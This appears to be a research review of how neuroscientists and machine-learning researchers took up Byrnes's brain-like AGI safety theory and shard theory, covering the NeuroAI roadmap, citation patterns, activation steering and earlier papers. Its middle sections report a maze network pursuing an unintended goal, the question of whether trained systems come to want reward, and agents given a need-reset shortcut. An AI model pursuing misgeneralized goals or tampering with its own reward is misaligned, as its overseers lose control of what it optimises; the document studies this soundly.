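The most visible academic response to Byrnes takes up about one page of *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), a preprint of roughly 100 pages that surveys how neuroscience might help make AI safe. Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues call it a roadmap and wrote it for neuroscientists who might contribute and for funders of AI safety who are considering neuroscience. The chapter on the brain's reward functions covers Byrnes's theory but not shard theory.

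### Byrnes in the NeuroAI roadmap

Many of the proposals the roadmap discusses came from white papers, blog posts and short presentations. The roadmap was meant to collect and develop them, so publishing on a forum did not disqualify Byrnes. It introduces his theory as "a series of blog posts" by an AI safety researcher and outlines it for neuroscientists who might like the framework but do not know the AI safety literature.

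The outline covers the two subsystems and repeats Byrnes's original estimate that 96% of the brain learns from scratch, a figure he no longer uses. It also includes his view that an adult's learning subsystem is too complicated to understand directly. He would rather study the learning algorithms and the signals that train them. The outline also covers his plan to reverse-engineer the innate drives behind human social behaviour, edit them, and install them in an AGI.

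The outline leaves out the part of the theory that took Byrnes the most explaining, which is how thought assessors learn and how an innate circuit could respond to a learned concept such as "colleague". Just before the outline, the authors call it an open question how the brain builds learned rewards, such as money or artistic taste, out of innate ones. They mention the idea that money becomes rewarding because it buys food, but they do not present Byrnes's mechanism as a possible answer.

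They borrow Byrnes's term "N-entry scorecard" but use it for a reward with many components, such as food, sleep and affection. Byrnes's scorecard contains the thought assessors' predictions, which connect innate circuits to learned concepts. The outline is closer to Byrnes's meaning, since it describes the scorecard as a short-term predictor of reward.

Mineault and colleagues assess how much each of the main approaches in their roadmap could improve safety and how feasible it is. They decline to evaluate Byrnes's proposal separately because they think it overlaps substantially with others they discuss. One of these is the 2019 framework of Blake Richards and his co-authors, which Byrnes criticises for overlooking the difference between the two subsystems in his theory. Mineault and colleagues call Byrnes's series "a valuable synthesis and accessible introduction" to neuroscience for AI safety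 readers, and later include it among some "prescient" proposals. This praise does not establish whether Byrnes is right about the cortex.

A separate evaluation might have revealed a disagreement among the people who wrote the roadmap. Anthony Zador of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, who co-wrote it, had argued in a 2019 paper that animals owe most of their behaviour to wiring specified in the genome and much less to clever learning. The roadmap cites that paper and discusses Zador's "genomic bottleneck", the idea that a small genome forces evolution to store wiring rules in compressed form. His view may be compatible with Byrnes's, since Byrnes also accepts that large-scale wiring and the brainstem are innate. But the roadmap gives the 96% figure without comment, although Zador was well placed to say whether it was a reasonable estimate.

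Byrnes's priorities also have little influence on the final recommendations. These include better devices to record brain activity, simulated animals and a reconstruction of the mouse cortex, but not a study of human social instincts or a test of learning from scratch. The chapter on reward does, however, recommend studying drives that many species share.

### The evidence in Marblestone's essay

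Marblestone explains thought assessors at length in *Asterisk* and describes several findings that he thinks support the theory. He runs the non-profit Convergent Research and used to work on the neuroscience team at Google DeepMind.

Marblestone begins with a 2023 *Nature* paper in which Fei Chen and colleagues reported that a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. He argues that we should expect this if Byrnes's theory is right, because a learning subsystem needs only a general scaffold and a learning algorithm, while a steering subsystem has to contain a great deal of information about what a particular species needs. Mineault and colleagues make a similar point using another atlas of the mouse brain.

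The finding fits the theory, but it would fit others too. The same regions control breathing, body temperature and hormones, and might need many kinds of cells for those jobs alone. The number of cell types also doesn't show how the cortex is wired at birth, because genes could connect a few kinds of cells in very specific ways, as an engineer can build many circuits from a few standard components.

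Songbirds provide more direct evidence about reward. A young bird memorises an older tutor's song and then practises it thousands of times. Its dopamine neurons respond to whether a note came out closer to the tutor's song or further from it. These error signals are suppressed when the bird sings to a mate. The bird's reward signal therefore depends on something it has learned and on its social situation, as Byrnes's theory requires of human rewards.

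Marblestone suggests that songbirds have something like a thought assessor for matching their tutor's song, but a thought assessor learns by predicting a signal from the steering subsystem, and he doesn't say which signal this one would predict. Mineault and colleagues, including Emily Mackevicius, who has published on song learning, describe the process without thought assessors. In their account, brain areas involved in remembering the tutor's song evaluate the bird's singing and send the result to the reward circuits. Songbirds show that a learned memory can affect reward, but not that it does so in the way Byrnes proposes.

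Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neurons, which send signals to different compartments of the mushroom body, the fly's centre for learning associations. Marblestone takes this as a sign that brains have long been able to train many assessors side by side. This makes the large number of assessors in Byrnes's theory easier to believe. But Byrnes compared mammals with fruit flies in a 2021 post, before he wrote the series, so the fly evidence helped to shape the theory and is not an independent test of it.

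Marblestone considers laughter one of Byrnes's best-developed examples. Byrnes thinks that circuits in the hypothalamus make an animal laugh when it detects mild signs of danger but is otherwise safe, as in a play fight. Marblestone writes that researchers have found these circuits in rats they tickled. Marblestone then says "we can imagine" a thought assessor learning to predict laughter in more abstract situations, which would explain why people laugh at jokes or when they are nervous. The rat experiments did not test this second step. They support the much less controversial claim that laughter begins as an innate reflex.

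None of this research set out to test Byrnes's theory, and a theory assembled from the neuroscience literature should fit much of it. Stronger support would come from a result that Byrnes had predicted and rival theories had not. Marblestone does not consider the theory's details validated, but he thinks testing them now, without a more unified map of the brain, would be something of a fishing expedition. He thinks proper tests would need very large brain-mapping projects and new research groups, which would probably take more than a few years to produce results.

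He also notes that Byrnes had predecessors. In 2012 Ullman, Harari and Dorfman published a computer model of how infants might learn to recognise hands. An innate mechanism detects when one object makes another move, and the model labels the likely cause as a hand. It can then learn where people are looking, on the assumption that they tend to look at hands. A neuroscientist could cite this paper, without mentioning Byrnes, for the general idea that complex concepts can be learned from simple innate signals.

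### Why a laboratory might not take up the theory

In December 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Adam Marblestone how people learn so much from so little data (*Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*). Marblestone said he had recently become "obsessed" with Byrnes's theories. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, had said on the same podcast that he knew of no good theory of how evolution encodes high-level desires. Marblestone thought Byrnes essentially had one.

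An innate circuit may make someone flinch at a small dark thing moving quickly towards them. But Patel sensibly pointed out that people also react when a friend tells them there is a spider on their back, even though no innate signal has ever trained them to fear that sentence.

Marblestone answered, in effect, that a thought assessor predicts the flinch and comes to rely on the learned concept of a spider, which the friend's warning also activates. This clearly explains how a learned fear could spread to new situations, which is the part of the theory that the roadmap left out.

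Byrnes mostly placed these predictors, the thought assessors, in the amygdala and the cortex, whereas his essay had placed them mainly in the extended striatum. The descriptions overlap because he counts part of the amygdala as extended striatum. Still, an experimenter trying to record from a thought assessor would need a more exact location.

Patel found it remarkable that Byrnes, a former physicist, had made these connections. Marblestone attributed this partly to academic incentives. An academic who liked the theory would have to ask what the next experiment was, how to train a graduate student on it, and "How am I going to publish a paper on this?" Marblestone called the work very speculative, but said Byrnes had pulled together a lot of existing neuroscience.

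This explanation has little to do with LessWrong, because a laboratory that found the same theory in a journal would still need an experiment it could afford to run. But this is only Marblestone's opinion, and he does not run a university laboratory.

### How many independent readers these sources represent

Marblestone, who co-wrote the roadmap with 14 others, had commented on drafts of Byrnes's series. He had already proposed a similar view in 2016, that evolution built many specialised training signals into the brain. Because he was involved in the roadmap, the essay and the interview, they are not three separate cases of neuroscientists discovering Byrnes's work.

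The other 14 authors did put their names to the page on Byrnes, so the roadmap is evidence of somewhat wider interest. Five of the 15 list a university:

- Joanne Peng, at Princeton and MIT
- Julian Jara-Ettinger, at Yale
- Marcelo Mattar, at New York University
- Sophia Sanborn and Andreas Tolias, at Stanford

Zador works at a large research institute, as does Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute. The other eight, including Mineault and Marblestone, list only foundations or independent research organisations as their affiliations. The most detailed public support for Byrnes thus comes from someone outside the universities, while the academics who helped write the roadmap have endorsed a short, mostly descriptive summary.

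### The *Brain Inspired* episode

Byrnes reached another audience of neuroscientists in October 2022, five months after he finished the series, through a 90-minute appearance on *Brain Inspired*, a podcast about the overlap between neuroscience and AI. Its host, Paul Middlebrooks, is a neuroscientist by training. Marblestone apparently had no part in the episode.

The episode did not test the neuroscience much. Byrnes spent more than half an hour on AGI and its dangers before explaining his model of the brain. Middlebrooks said he had very little concern about AGI. He had struggled with Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* because it seemed to him a long chain of "ifs" whose combined probability quickly fell towards zero.

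Byrnes then introduced learning from scratch, an idea he called central to how he thinks about the brain. He said neuroscientists discussed it too little and did not all agree with him. Middlebrooks checked that Byrnes's 96% figure was by volume and moved on to the steering subsystem. When Middlebrooks asked how the two subsystems communicate, Byrnes said he wished he had a better answer. He was still "a little hazy", for example, on what certain receptors in the striatum do.

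Some of the podcast's supporters also asked him questions. One doubted that a being clever enough to destroy humanity would be unmoved by our best ethical theories. Another asked whether building AI to resemble the brain made it more likely to suffer. These are reasonable questions, but asking them did not require any knowledge of neuroscience.

Byrnes wrote in *Me (Steve Byrnes) on the Brain Inspired podcast* that he had kept things simple and avoided jargon on the show because he assumed most listeners would be unfamiliar with AGI or sceptical about it. He was generally happy with the result, though he thought he had misspoken in many places. Such an introduction can make neuroscientists aware of a theory, but they would have to read the posts to find its weak points.

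### Why citation counts are too low

Nobody appears to have published a count of the academic works that cite Byrnes's series. An automatic count would miss many of them, for several reasons:

- **Forum posts are not standard academic documents.** Academic search engines mainly list papers and books, so a citation of a post may have no entry to count towards.
- **The series has many addresses.** Each post has one page on LessWrong and another on the Alignment Forum, and the PDF has two DOIs. Byrnes also announced the end of the series on the EA Forum, in *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety series just finished*.
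- **Authors cite the work in different ways.** Mineault and colleagues list the series under "Steve Byrnes" with an Alignment Forum address, and his 2021 post on fruit flies under "Steven Byrnes" with a LessWrong address. Software has to recognise that these are the same person.
- **The PDF is newer than the roadmap.** The roadmap's citations therefore lead to forum pages and would not count towards the PDF.
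- **Essays and interviews rarely have reference lists.** Marblestone's essay and his interview with Patel would probably add nothing to a count, though they explain the theory more fully than the roadmap does.

A citation count would also miss the neuroscientists Byrnes has reached by email, and he believes there are more of them than a journal would have brought him. It would treat all citations alike, whether a paper tested the theory, summarised it or only mentioned it. The roadmap would add one or two to the total, even though its authors declined to evaluate the proposal.

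### What three papers on reward cite

Another approach is to look at researchers who write about the origin of rewards or values, and see whether they use the theories. Three recent papers deal with this subject:

- Minai (2025), in *Bounded Alignment*, argues that AGI will need drives of its own, as animals do, and that nobody can align such a system perfectly.
- Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, ask whether a single number can represent everything an animal pursues.
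- Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025), in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, define reward by the needs of the body.

| Paper | Where the authors work | Explanation of drives or rewards | Byrnes or shard theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minai | University of Cincinnati (engineering) | Evolution gave animals drives such as self-preservation and curiosity | Cites neither, but cites the roadmap |
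| Hamidi and Deacon | Tübingen (computer science) and Berkeley (anthropology) | Rewards come from bodily needs, which come from evolution | Cites neither when explaining rewards |
| Yoshida and colleagues | Kyoto, the Technical University of Berlin and the École Normale Supérieure in Paris | Reward is the reduction of a bodily need | Cites neither when explaining rewards |

None of the three papers cites Byrnes or shard theory directly on this subject, though one cites an intermediary. This count covers all 94 references in Minai's paper, but only the passages in the other two that explain where rewards come from. The three papers can illustrate why a researcher might ignore the theories, but they were not chosen at random, so they cannot show how often researchers do.

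Yoshida and colleagues start from homeostasis, the body's effort to keep quantities such as temperature and water near their best levels. They call the body's distance from those levels the drive. The reward for an event is the drive before it minus the drive after it. Suppose an animal is three units short of water. If it drinks two, it is one unit short, so its reward is 3 − 1 = 2. If it drinks two units when it needs none, it ends up two units over, so its reward is 0 − 2 = −2.

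The homeostatic account explains where the reward for drinking comes from without asking a programmer to choose it. It does not explain why someone feels ashamed in front of a colleague, which is the kind of feeling thought assessors are meant to explain. Byrnes could accept the account as a description of one part of the steering subsystem, although Yoshida and colleagues could explain thirst without any of his ideas.

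Hamidi and Deacon's argument is closer to a disagreement. They consider an animal that wants as much food as possible while keeping its risk of death within a limit. In an invented example, the limit is 5%, a dangerous place offers 10 units of food at 8% risk, and a safe one offers 4 units at 2%. The animal can't always go to the dangerous place, but if it divides its time equally, it gets an average of 7 units at 5% risk, which is better than always going to the safe place.

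If the animal were maximising the average of a single reward, it could always do at least as well by choosing one place and staying there. Hamidi and Deacon conclude that no such reward can represent a goal of this kind. Byrnes's steering subsystem combines many predictions into one overall value for each thought, so he would need to explain how this step handles limits that an animal must not exceed. But Hamidi and Deacon also cite evidence that different dopamine neurons carry different error signals, which fits his long list of separate predictions.

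Minai comes closest to Byrnes's practical aim. He wants developers to give AGI innate characteristics that make it easier to align, and to teach it values in stages, as people teach children. He cites the roadmap and praises it as detailed and insightful, but considers its methods too ambitious for present-day neuroscience. He could have come across Byrnes in the roadmap, but the manuscript is about 100 pages long and he may not have read the page that mentions Byrnes.

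### Reasons for the silence

Minai's reference list also includes a 2019 LessWrong post, a record of a debate among several AI researchers and Zador. The roadmap cites LessWrong too. These citations are evidence against the idea that academics refuse on principle to cite a forum, but they come from people who were already interested in AI safety. A specialist on the hypothalamus without that interest might never come across LessWrong, and would leave no record of why they hadn't heard of a theory published there.

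Little evidence suggests that neuroscientists stayed silent because they had read Byrnes's theory and rejected it. None of the researchers discussed here argues against it, and Mineault and colleagues plainly like it. However, a neuroscientist who read a few posts and thought them wrong would gain little by publishing a rebuttal, so the lack of published criticism doesn't show whether neuroscientists rejected the theory or never read it.

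Shard theory has had even less attention from academic neuroscientists. In his essay, Marblestone names Byrnes and Beren Millidge as two of the few researchers who connect this picture of the brain with alignment. He does not mention Pope and Turner, although they share Byrnes's assumption that the cortex learns from scratch. All three published on the same sites, so the venue cannot explain the difference. Byrnes names particular brain structures and says what he thinks they do, which gives neuroscientists something to look for. Pope and Turner write mostly about how values form and say little about anatomy.

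Byrnes's subject probably also explains much of the silence about him. He wants to understand the brain well enough to build safe AGI, which he considers far easier than understanding it completely. Most neuroscientists have other aims, and few work on his central question. Mineault and colleagues found surprisingly little research on how the brain encodes innate rewards, with songbirds a notable exception. Studies of reward in people usually isolate one mechanism at a time, for example with gambling tasks. The innate rewards behind affection, recognition and parental care remain poorly understood, so there are still few papers that would be expected to cite Byrnes.

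## What machine-learning researchers took up

Shard theory was more likely to get attention in machine learning than in neuroscience, because Pope and Turner both came from computer science and their theory is partly about how neural networks learn. Pope's doctoral research was on another subject, applying language-processing techniques to biological data, according to his introduction on AXRP. Turner, however, supervised experiments by a group that called itself Team Shard.

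The group posted two main results on LessWrong between March and May 2023, and both were on arXiv by October. One was a finding about a network that solves mazes, and the other was a method for steering language models.

### The maze experiment

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a network that other researchers, including Krueger, had trained to find cheese in computer-generated mazes. During training, the cheese was always in the 25 squares at the top right, and the network received a reward of 10 for reaching it. In the tests, the cheese could be anywhere. The network sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top-right corner instead.

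The team looked at about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and the corner split, and tried to predict which one the network would take. Always guessing "cheese" was right 71.4% of the time, and a statistical model using three distances was right 82.4% of the time. The network was more likely to go for the cheese when the straight-line distance from the fork was short, even if walls made the route long. Mini and colleagues concluded that the network had learned several goals and that its surroundings affected which one it pursued. This is similar to shard theory's account of people.

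The team then looked inside the network, which turns an image of the maze into a move by passing grids of numbers, called activations, through a series of layers. A layer about halfway through has 128 grids, and high numbers in 11 of them marked the position of the cheese. When the team replaced these 11 grids with those from a maze where the cheese was elsewhere, the network's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of 200 mazes. When the replacements came from a maze with cheese in the same place, the move changed in only 11%. Raising just one of the layer's 32,768 activations often sent the network to a different part of the maze, though some places were much harder to send it to than others.

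In another technique, the team recorded the activations with and without the cheese present and called the difference the "cheese vector". If the layer had only two activations, they might be (1, 3) with cheese and (0, 2) without, so the vector would be (1, 1). Subtracting this vector as the network moved through the maze made it much less likely to turn towards the cheese. Adding the vector had no effect.

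A LessWrong reader asked why the team described one of the 11 grids as part of the network's motivation, when it might only record where the cheese was. The reply was that any motivation must ultimately consist of simple operations like these. But the paper partly supports the reader's objection, because subtracting the cheese vector often had the same effect as hiding the cheese. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the network's behaviour depends on context than that the team found something like a desire.

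### What the arXiv paper left out

| | Forum post, March 2023 | arXiv paper, October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Terms for what the network learned | Goals, a "cheese shard" and "subshards" | "Multiple, context-dependent goals" |
| Distances used for prediction | Four | Three |
| Accuracy, and accuracy of always guessing "cheese" | 83.3% and 69.1% | 82.4% and 71.4% |
| Evidence that the team could redirect the network | Selected and random examples | Also measurements across 100 mazes |
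| Mention of shard theory | Yes | No |

The paper thanks Pope for helpful conversations but does not mention shards, human values or the brain. It cites one LessWrong post on a related experiment and one Alignment Forum post for a method it uses, so a general avoidance of forum sources does not explain the omission.

The forum post had not relied on neuroscience either. It used shard theory's vocabulary, but all its evidence came from the network. One reader saw no connection to the theory except the name Team Shard, and was told that most of the connection would come in a later post. Academics who read the paper therefore had no neuroscience to reject, and nothing in it would have led them to the theory of human values.

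The forum did help with the statistics. A reader warned that the distances in the post were correlated with one another, which can make estimates of their separate effects misleading. The team investigated and dropped one of the four distances, which it had already suspected was an artefact, so the paper reports only the other three.

### Steering language models

Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, applied the same kind of arithmetic to text. To make a model's output more loving, they ran it on the word "Love" and then on the word "Hate", and recorded its activations at one layer each time. They subtracted the second set from the first to get a steering vector. While the model was processing a new prompt, they added a multiple of this vector to its activations at that layer:

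new activations = old activations + c × (activations for "Love" − activations for "Hate")

The number c sets the strength of the effect. Given the prompt "I hate you because", the unmodified model continued with an insult, while the steered model wrote "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever". A vector for weddings, applied at the best layer, made GPT-2-XL, an early OpenAI model, mention weddings in more than 90% of its answers, up from about 2%. The method requires no further training.

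Shard theory was not an obvious source of this idea. Turner thought of the cheese vector after reading about a "truth vector" in language models, and the maze post included the joke "Who cares about a lit review or some fancy theory". The closest the steering paper comes to the theory is one sentence of speculation that the method changes a model's "currently active mixture of goals and priorities".

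The forum version, posted in May 2023, attracted both help and criticism. The team had searched for about an hour without finding a vector that would make the model speak French, but a reader found one that worked. Another reader, posting as Dan H, complained that the post included too little about similar research and did not show whether the method performed as well as competing methods. He said a machine-learning venue would probably demand such a comparison. When a moderator defended the post, another critic wrote that most people with the expertise to raise these points had given up doing so on LessWrong. One author thanked a critic for a longer comment and expected it to improve the paper.

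The comparisons came later and made the method look less impressive. In an October 2024 version of the paper, Turner and colleagues claimed the best results yet on reducing toxic language and on turning negative film reviews positive. They also thanked an anonymous reviewer from ICML, a major machine-learning conference. In a later version, prepared for the ICLR conference in 2025, they withdrew the claim. That version is on co-author Gavin Leech's website under the paper's original title, *Activation Addition* (2023).

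On one standard test, steering reduced toxicity by 20%, while the best rival reduced it by 29%. On text from /pol/, an online board known for abuse, steering reduced it by 6% and the best rival by 37%, and the steered text was much less fluent. The authors explained that stronger methods had appeared since their first tests, and that steering did not reliably do better across datasets. Conference reviewers may have asked for some of these comparisons, as Dan H had predicted.

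### Later research on steering

Other researchers used the steering paper, although Leech's website still lists it as a preprint. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues averaged the differences over many pairs of examples instead of relying on one. Turner was a co-author, and a peer-reviewed conference on language processing published the paper in 2024. By 2025 the wider field was large enough for a peer-reviewed journal to publish a survey of it, *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models*, by Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues. Krueger, who had urged alignment researchers to write for such venues, was a co-author.

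Researchers were still citing the original paper in 2026. *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2026) lists it under its old title. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) uses the new title and lists the paper twice in a row. Automatic citation counts could therefore miss some citations or count others twice.

Much of the later work is critical:

- *Steering off Course* (2025) reports that many models showed no improvement under the steering methods it tested, and that some got worse.
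- Hao et al. (2025), in *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering*, found steering reliable only in contexts similar to the examples used to build the vector. It also made models worse at predicting text in general, though larger models suffered less.
- *A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs*, which describes work at two university groups, reaches similar conclusions about reliability. Its authors posted it on the Alignment Forum.

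Anyone with an open model can test the method and publish a failure without taking a position on how the cortex works, which is a kind of scrutiny that shard theory never had.

Turner's team was one of several possible sources of the field. Turner and colleagues credit earlier researchers with finding steering vectors by a slower method, and say another group independently developed a technique similar to theirs. In 2024 Anthropic released a version of Claude that kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge because researchers had altered its activations. Turner then complained on LessWrong that people cited his maze and steering papers too little, and asked readers to cite them.

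The method is now used in work far removed from the theory, such as a recent study of pleasant and unpleasant states in language models. In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, Berg and Kaiser (2026) had models write about two imaginary zones with meaningless names. They steered the models towards a positive or negative state while the models wrote about one zone, then switched the steering off and asked them to choose a zone. In one version, the text was identical in every condition and only the stored activations differed. Five of the seven models still clearly tended to choose the zone they had written about in the more positive state.

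Berg and Kaiser cite Turner's steering paper, among others, for the technique. They cite psychologists and neuroscientists such as Kent Berridge on how feelings affect action in animals. They mention neither shard theory nor Byrnes in their review of related research, although shard theory and Byrnes's work are both about how rewards produce desires.

### Turner's argument about reward

In July 2022 Turner posted "Reward is not the optimization target" on the forums, and its argument is much closer to the theory. Turner argued that reward is mainly a signal that determines what the training algorithm strengthens. Many people had assumed that a system trained with rewards would end up wanting reward. If a robot receives reward whenever it puts rubbish in a bin, training strengthens whatever the robot was computing beforehand. Those computations are probably about rubbish and bins, since the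 robot may have no concept of reward. The robot could still come to want reward, but the claim that it would needs a separate argument.

The maze network, for example, earned no reward for reaching the top-right corner area unless it also found the cheese, which could be in any of 25 squares. Yet it learned to head for the corner even when this took it away from the cheese. In the LessWrong discussion, Turner used this to argue against the view that training is a search for whichever goal earns the most reward. A reader replied that he had never really seen anyone hold that view in such a simple form.

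Researchers who write about reward do not always cite Turner's post, even when their subject is close to his. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) question the idea that maximising reward can represent every goal, pointing out that it can do so only if the goal meets five mathematical conditions. One condition is that any two outcomes are comparable, which may not hold for happiness and justice. Their discussion of reward does not cite Turner, but they ask which goals a designer can express as a reward, while Turner asks what a system learns from one.

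*Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) comes closer to Turner's question. Metoyer trained simulated agents to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. The agents also had three needs, for exploring, picking things up and opening doors, and received reward for reducing them, as in the homeostatic account of Yoshida and colleagues. Each need started at 0.5, so the drive, which was the sum of their squares, started at 3 × 0.5² = 0.75. An agent could therefore get at most 0.75 in total reward per episode from reducing its needs.

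Metoyer gave some agents an extra action that instantly reset their needs to zero. They could still earn more than 0.75 in reward by finishing the task, without giving up the reset. But only 2 of 80 training runs produced an agent that reliably finished, compared with 71 of 80 without the extra action. Most of the agents with the reset failed to learn the behaviour that would have earned the most reward.

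This result fits Turner's distinction between what a reward function favours and what training produces. It does not show that the agents had acquired other goals, because they still chose actions almost at random. Metoyer cites earlier work on agents that tamper with their own rewards, but nothing by Turner, Pope or Byrnes.

These two papers are too few to show how often academics cite Turner's post. It is more telling that Mini and colleagues also leave the post out of their maze paper, which Turner supervised. To support the point that a trained system can competently pursue an unintended goal, they cite two arXiv papers, including the study by Krueger and others that produced the maze network. A researcher making this point can cite that experiment and has little need for Turner's more general argument.

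### Whether the venue or the kind of work mattered

The steering paper may have done better than shard theory because it was on arXiv, or because other researchers could reuse it. The two explanations are hard to separate because Team Shard put its experiments on arXiv and left the theory on the forums. A fair test would need examples of all four combinations:

| | Published on a forum only | Also on arXiv |
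|---|---|---|
| Reusable method | Causal scrubbing, the method for testing explanations of networks that the maze paper takes from the Alignment Forum | Steering with activations |
| Theory or argument | "Reward is not the optimization target" | Manheim and Garrabrant's paper on Goodhart's law |

If venue affects citations, work in the right-hand column should receive more of them than similar work on the left. Methods should receive more citations than arguments in the same column if reuse matters. One example in each box is not enough to test either prediction, because the examples also differ in author and subject. Someone would have to collect many posts of each kind, match them by age and by how much forum readers liked them, and count citations to every version.

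The cases suggest that both explanations are partly right. The maze paper cites causal scrubbing from a forum, so an arXiv paper can take up a useful method that was never on arXiv. The people citing it were forum users, though. Manheim and Garrabrant's paper shows that conceptual work on arXiv can also attract citations, though its categories are easy for other authors to reuse.

Team Shard's maze and steering papers allow a cleaner comparison because they share several authors, began on LessWrong, and reached arXiv within two months of each other. The steering method works on any language model whose activations a researcher can change, while most of the maze results concern one small network. If the steering paper has far more citations, the forum cannot explain the difference. Counting citations to the steering post from before August 2023, when the paper reached arXiv, would also show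 whether academics were willing to cite the method while it was available only on a forum.

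## Whether journals would have served the theories better

Nobody can know what would have happened if Byrnes, Pope and Turner had sent manuscripts to journals in 2022. The best substitute is evidence from similar work that was published academically. Two groups published papers on the brain and AI safety in 2017 and 2018. Jeff Hawkins and Max Bennett, two technology entrepreneurs, published broad theories of the brain in neuroscience journals without working at a university.

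### Earlier papers on the brain and AI safety

Gopal Sarma of Emory University's medical school and Nick Hay of the company Vicarious AI asked much the same question as Byrnes. In *Mammalian Value Systems* (2017), they divided human values into three parts: values that people share with other mammals, human cognition, and several thousand years of social and cultural history. They suggested giving an AI the mammalian part and letting it learn the rest by observing people. An AI that starts with a better guess about human values needs fewer examples, so it should do less harm while it learns.

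The mammalian part resembles Byrnes's steering subsystem. In *Integrative Biological Simulation, Neuropsychology, and AI Safety*, Sarma, Safron and Hay (2018) gave it drives from research on animal emotion: play, panic/grief, fear, rage, seeking, lust and care. But they did not propose a mechanism, like Byrnes's thought assessors, to connect these drives to learned concepts.

*Mammalian Value Systems* appeared in *Informatica*, a computing journal, the year after Sarma and Hay posted it as a preprint. The journal's abstract refers to the "mammalian kingdom". Mammals are a class, and the preprint now has the right word. The mistake does not affect the argument, but a biologist reviewing the article would probably have noticed it.

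Sarma, Hay and Safron (2017), in *AI Safety and Reproducibility*, pointed out that many published psychology findings do not hold up when other researchers repeat the experiments, which is a problem for anyone who bases an AI on them. They wanted to identify "linchpin" findings, on which confidence in a whole body of research depends, and replicate those first. They also wanted experts to work on the most important disagreements.

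One of these disagreements, between Jaak Panksepp and Lisa Feldman Barrett, matters a great deal for Byrnes's theory. Panksepp traced emotions to innate circuits that mammals have kept through evolution, while Barrett thinks people mostly construct their emotions. If Barrett is right, the steering subsystem may contain much less than Byrnes expects. A reviewer who shared Barrett's view could have questioned his account of shame, which relies on an innate circuit.

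Sarma and colleagues published the six-page paper in September 2018, nine months after the preprint, in the proceedings of workshops at SAFECOMP, a conference on the safety of computer systems.

Jilk, Herd and colleagues came even closer to Byrnes's subject in *Anthropomorphic reasoning about neuromorphic AGI safety* (2017). By "neuromorphic" they meant an AGI that imitates the essential computations of human cognition. They argued that it is appropriate to compare such a system with people, and suggested that social drives might be essential to its intelligence as well as useful for making it friendly. Byrnes believes that a system can be intelligent without human social instincts, so he would have had a published opposing view to answer in a journal article.

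One of the four authors was Randall O'Reilly, the computational neuroscientist whom Byrnes later named as a likely supporter of learning from scratch. The article appeared in the *Journal of Experimental & Theoretical Artificial Intelligence*, and the authors credited three anonymous referees with improving it considerably.

Years later, one of the authors rejected the article's approach in a LessWrong comment, arguing that developers probably won't manage to copy human social instincts because these are hard to reverse-engineer. Even copying them might not be enough, the author added, because people behave well partly because of the societies they live in, and an AGI would not be in the same position. Someone who finds only the journal article will not learn that the author changed their mind.

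The comment also called Byrnes's attempt to reverse-engineer social instincts "lonely". A peer-reviewed article co-authored by an established neuroscientist had apparently drawn few others to the problem.

All three outlets specialise in computing, so academic publication did not guarantee reviewers who knew about the brain, though the editors may have found some.

### Brain theories from outside universities

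Hawkins co-founded the handheld computer maker Palm and later Numenta, a company that studies the neocortex, the largest part of the cortex. His theory starts with grid cells, neurons near the hippocampus that track an animal's location. *A Framework for Intelligence and Cortical Function Based on Grid Cells* (Hawkins, Lewis and colleagues, 2019) proposed that similar cells exist in every column (a patch of roughly one square millimetre) of the neocortex. When a finger explores a coffee cup, these cells would track its position on the cup, so the column could learn what the cup feels like at each point.

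They also predicted a type of neuron that nobody had observed, the displacement cell, which would represent how one object sits relative to another, such as a logo on the cup.

Hawkins and Byrnes both rely on the cortex being similar from one region to another. From this, Hawkins and colleagues concluded that language and abstract thought very probably use the same location-based mechanism as touch. They also argued from introspection that people perceive everything at some location. Their theory is at least as speculative as Byrnes's idea of learning from scratch, yet *Frontiers in Neural Circuits* published it in January 2019 as a "hypothesis and theory" article. Byrnes's theory was therefore not too speculative for at least one neuroscience journal.

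Hawkins and colleagues predicted that experimenters would find grid-like cells in layer 6 of the cortex and displacement cells in layer 5. Byrnes has not located thought assessors nearly so precisely, and a reviewer would probably have asked him to try.

Hawkins used other channels besides journals to reach neuroscientists. He and his co-authors posted a preprint in 2018, and they thank four people by name for feedback, including Michael Hasselmo, who has published extensively on grid cells. In a talk at MIT, *Have We Missed Half of What the Neocortex Does?*, Hawkins presented material from two earlier Numenta articles.

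Bennett is a better comparison with Byrnes because he was less well known. He runs Alby, a start-up that adds AI shopping assistants to websites, according to the biography accompanying *What Brains of the Past Teach Us About the AI of the Future*. *Five Breakthroughs* (Bennett, 2021) lists his affiliation as "Independent Researcher" and a Gmail address as his contact.

The article divides the evolution of the human brain into five steps, each of which gave animals a new general ability. The first is steering towards good things and away from bad ones. The second is learning from reward, in which neurons in the hypothalamus control the release of dopamine. Byrnes describes a similar role for the hypothalamus.

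*Frontiers in Neuroanatomy* received the manuscript on 10 April 2021, accepted it on 13 July and published it on 17 August, 129 days after submission. The journal names the two reviewers, Hans Hofmann of the University of Texas at Austin and Jon Arellano of Yale, so a neuroscientist who has never heard of Bennett can see which specialists assessed the article.

Few researchers have used it, however. In March 2026 the journal's page for *Five Breakthroughs* showed about 20,300 views but only 12 citations, fewer than three a year. Manheim and Garrabrant's preprint on Goodhart's law has several times as many citations. The subjects are too different for a fair comparison, but Bennett's experience shows that an outsider can satisfy two specialists and still have little influence on research.

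| Work | Outlet | Time to publication | Expert scrutiny or response |
|---|---|---|---|
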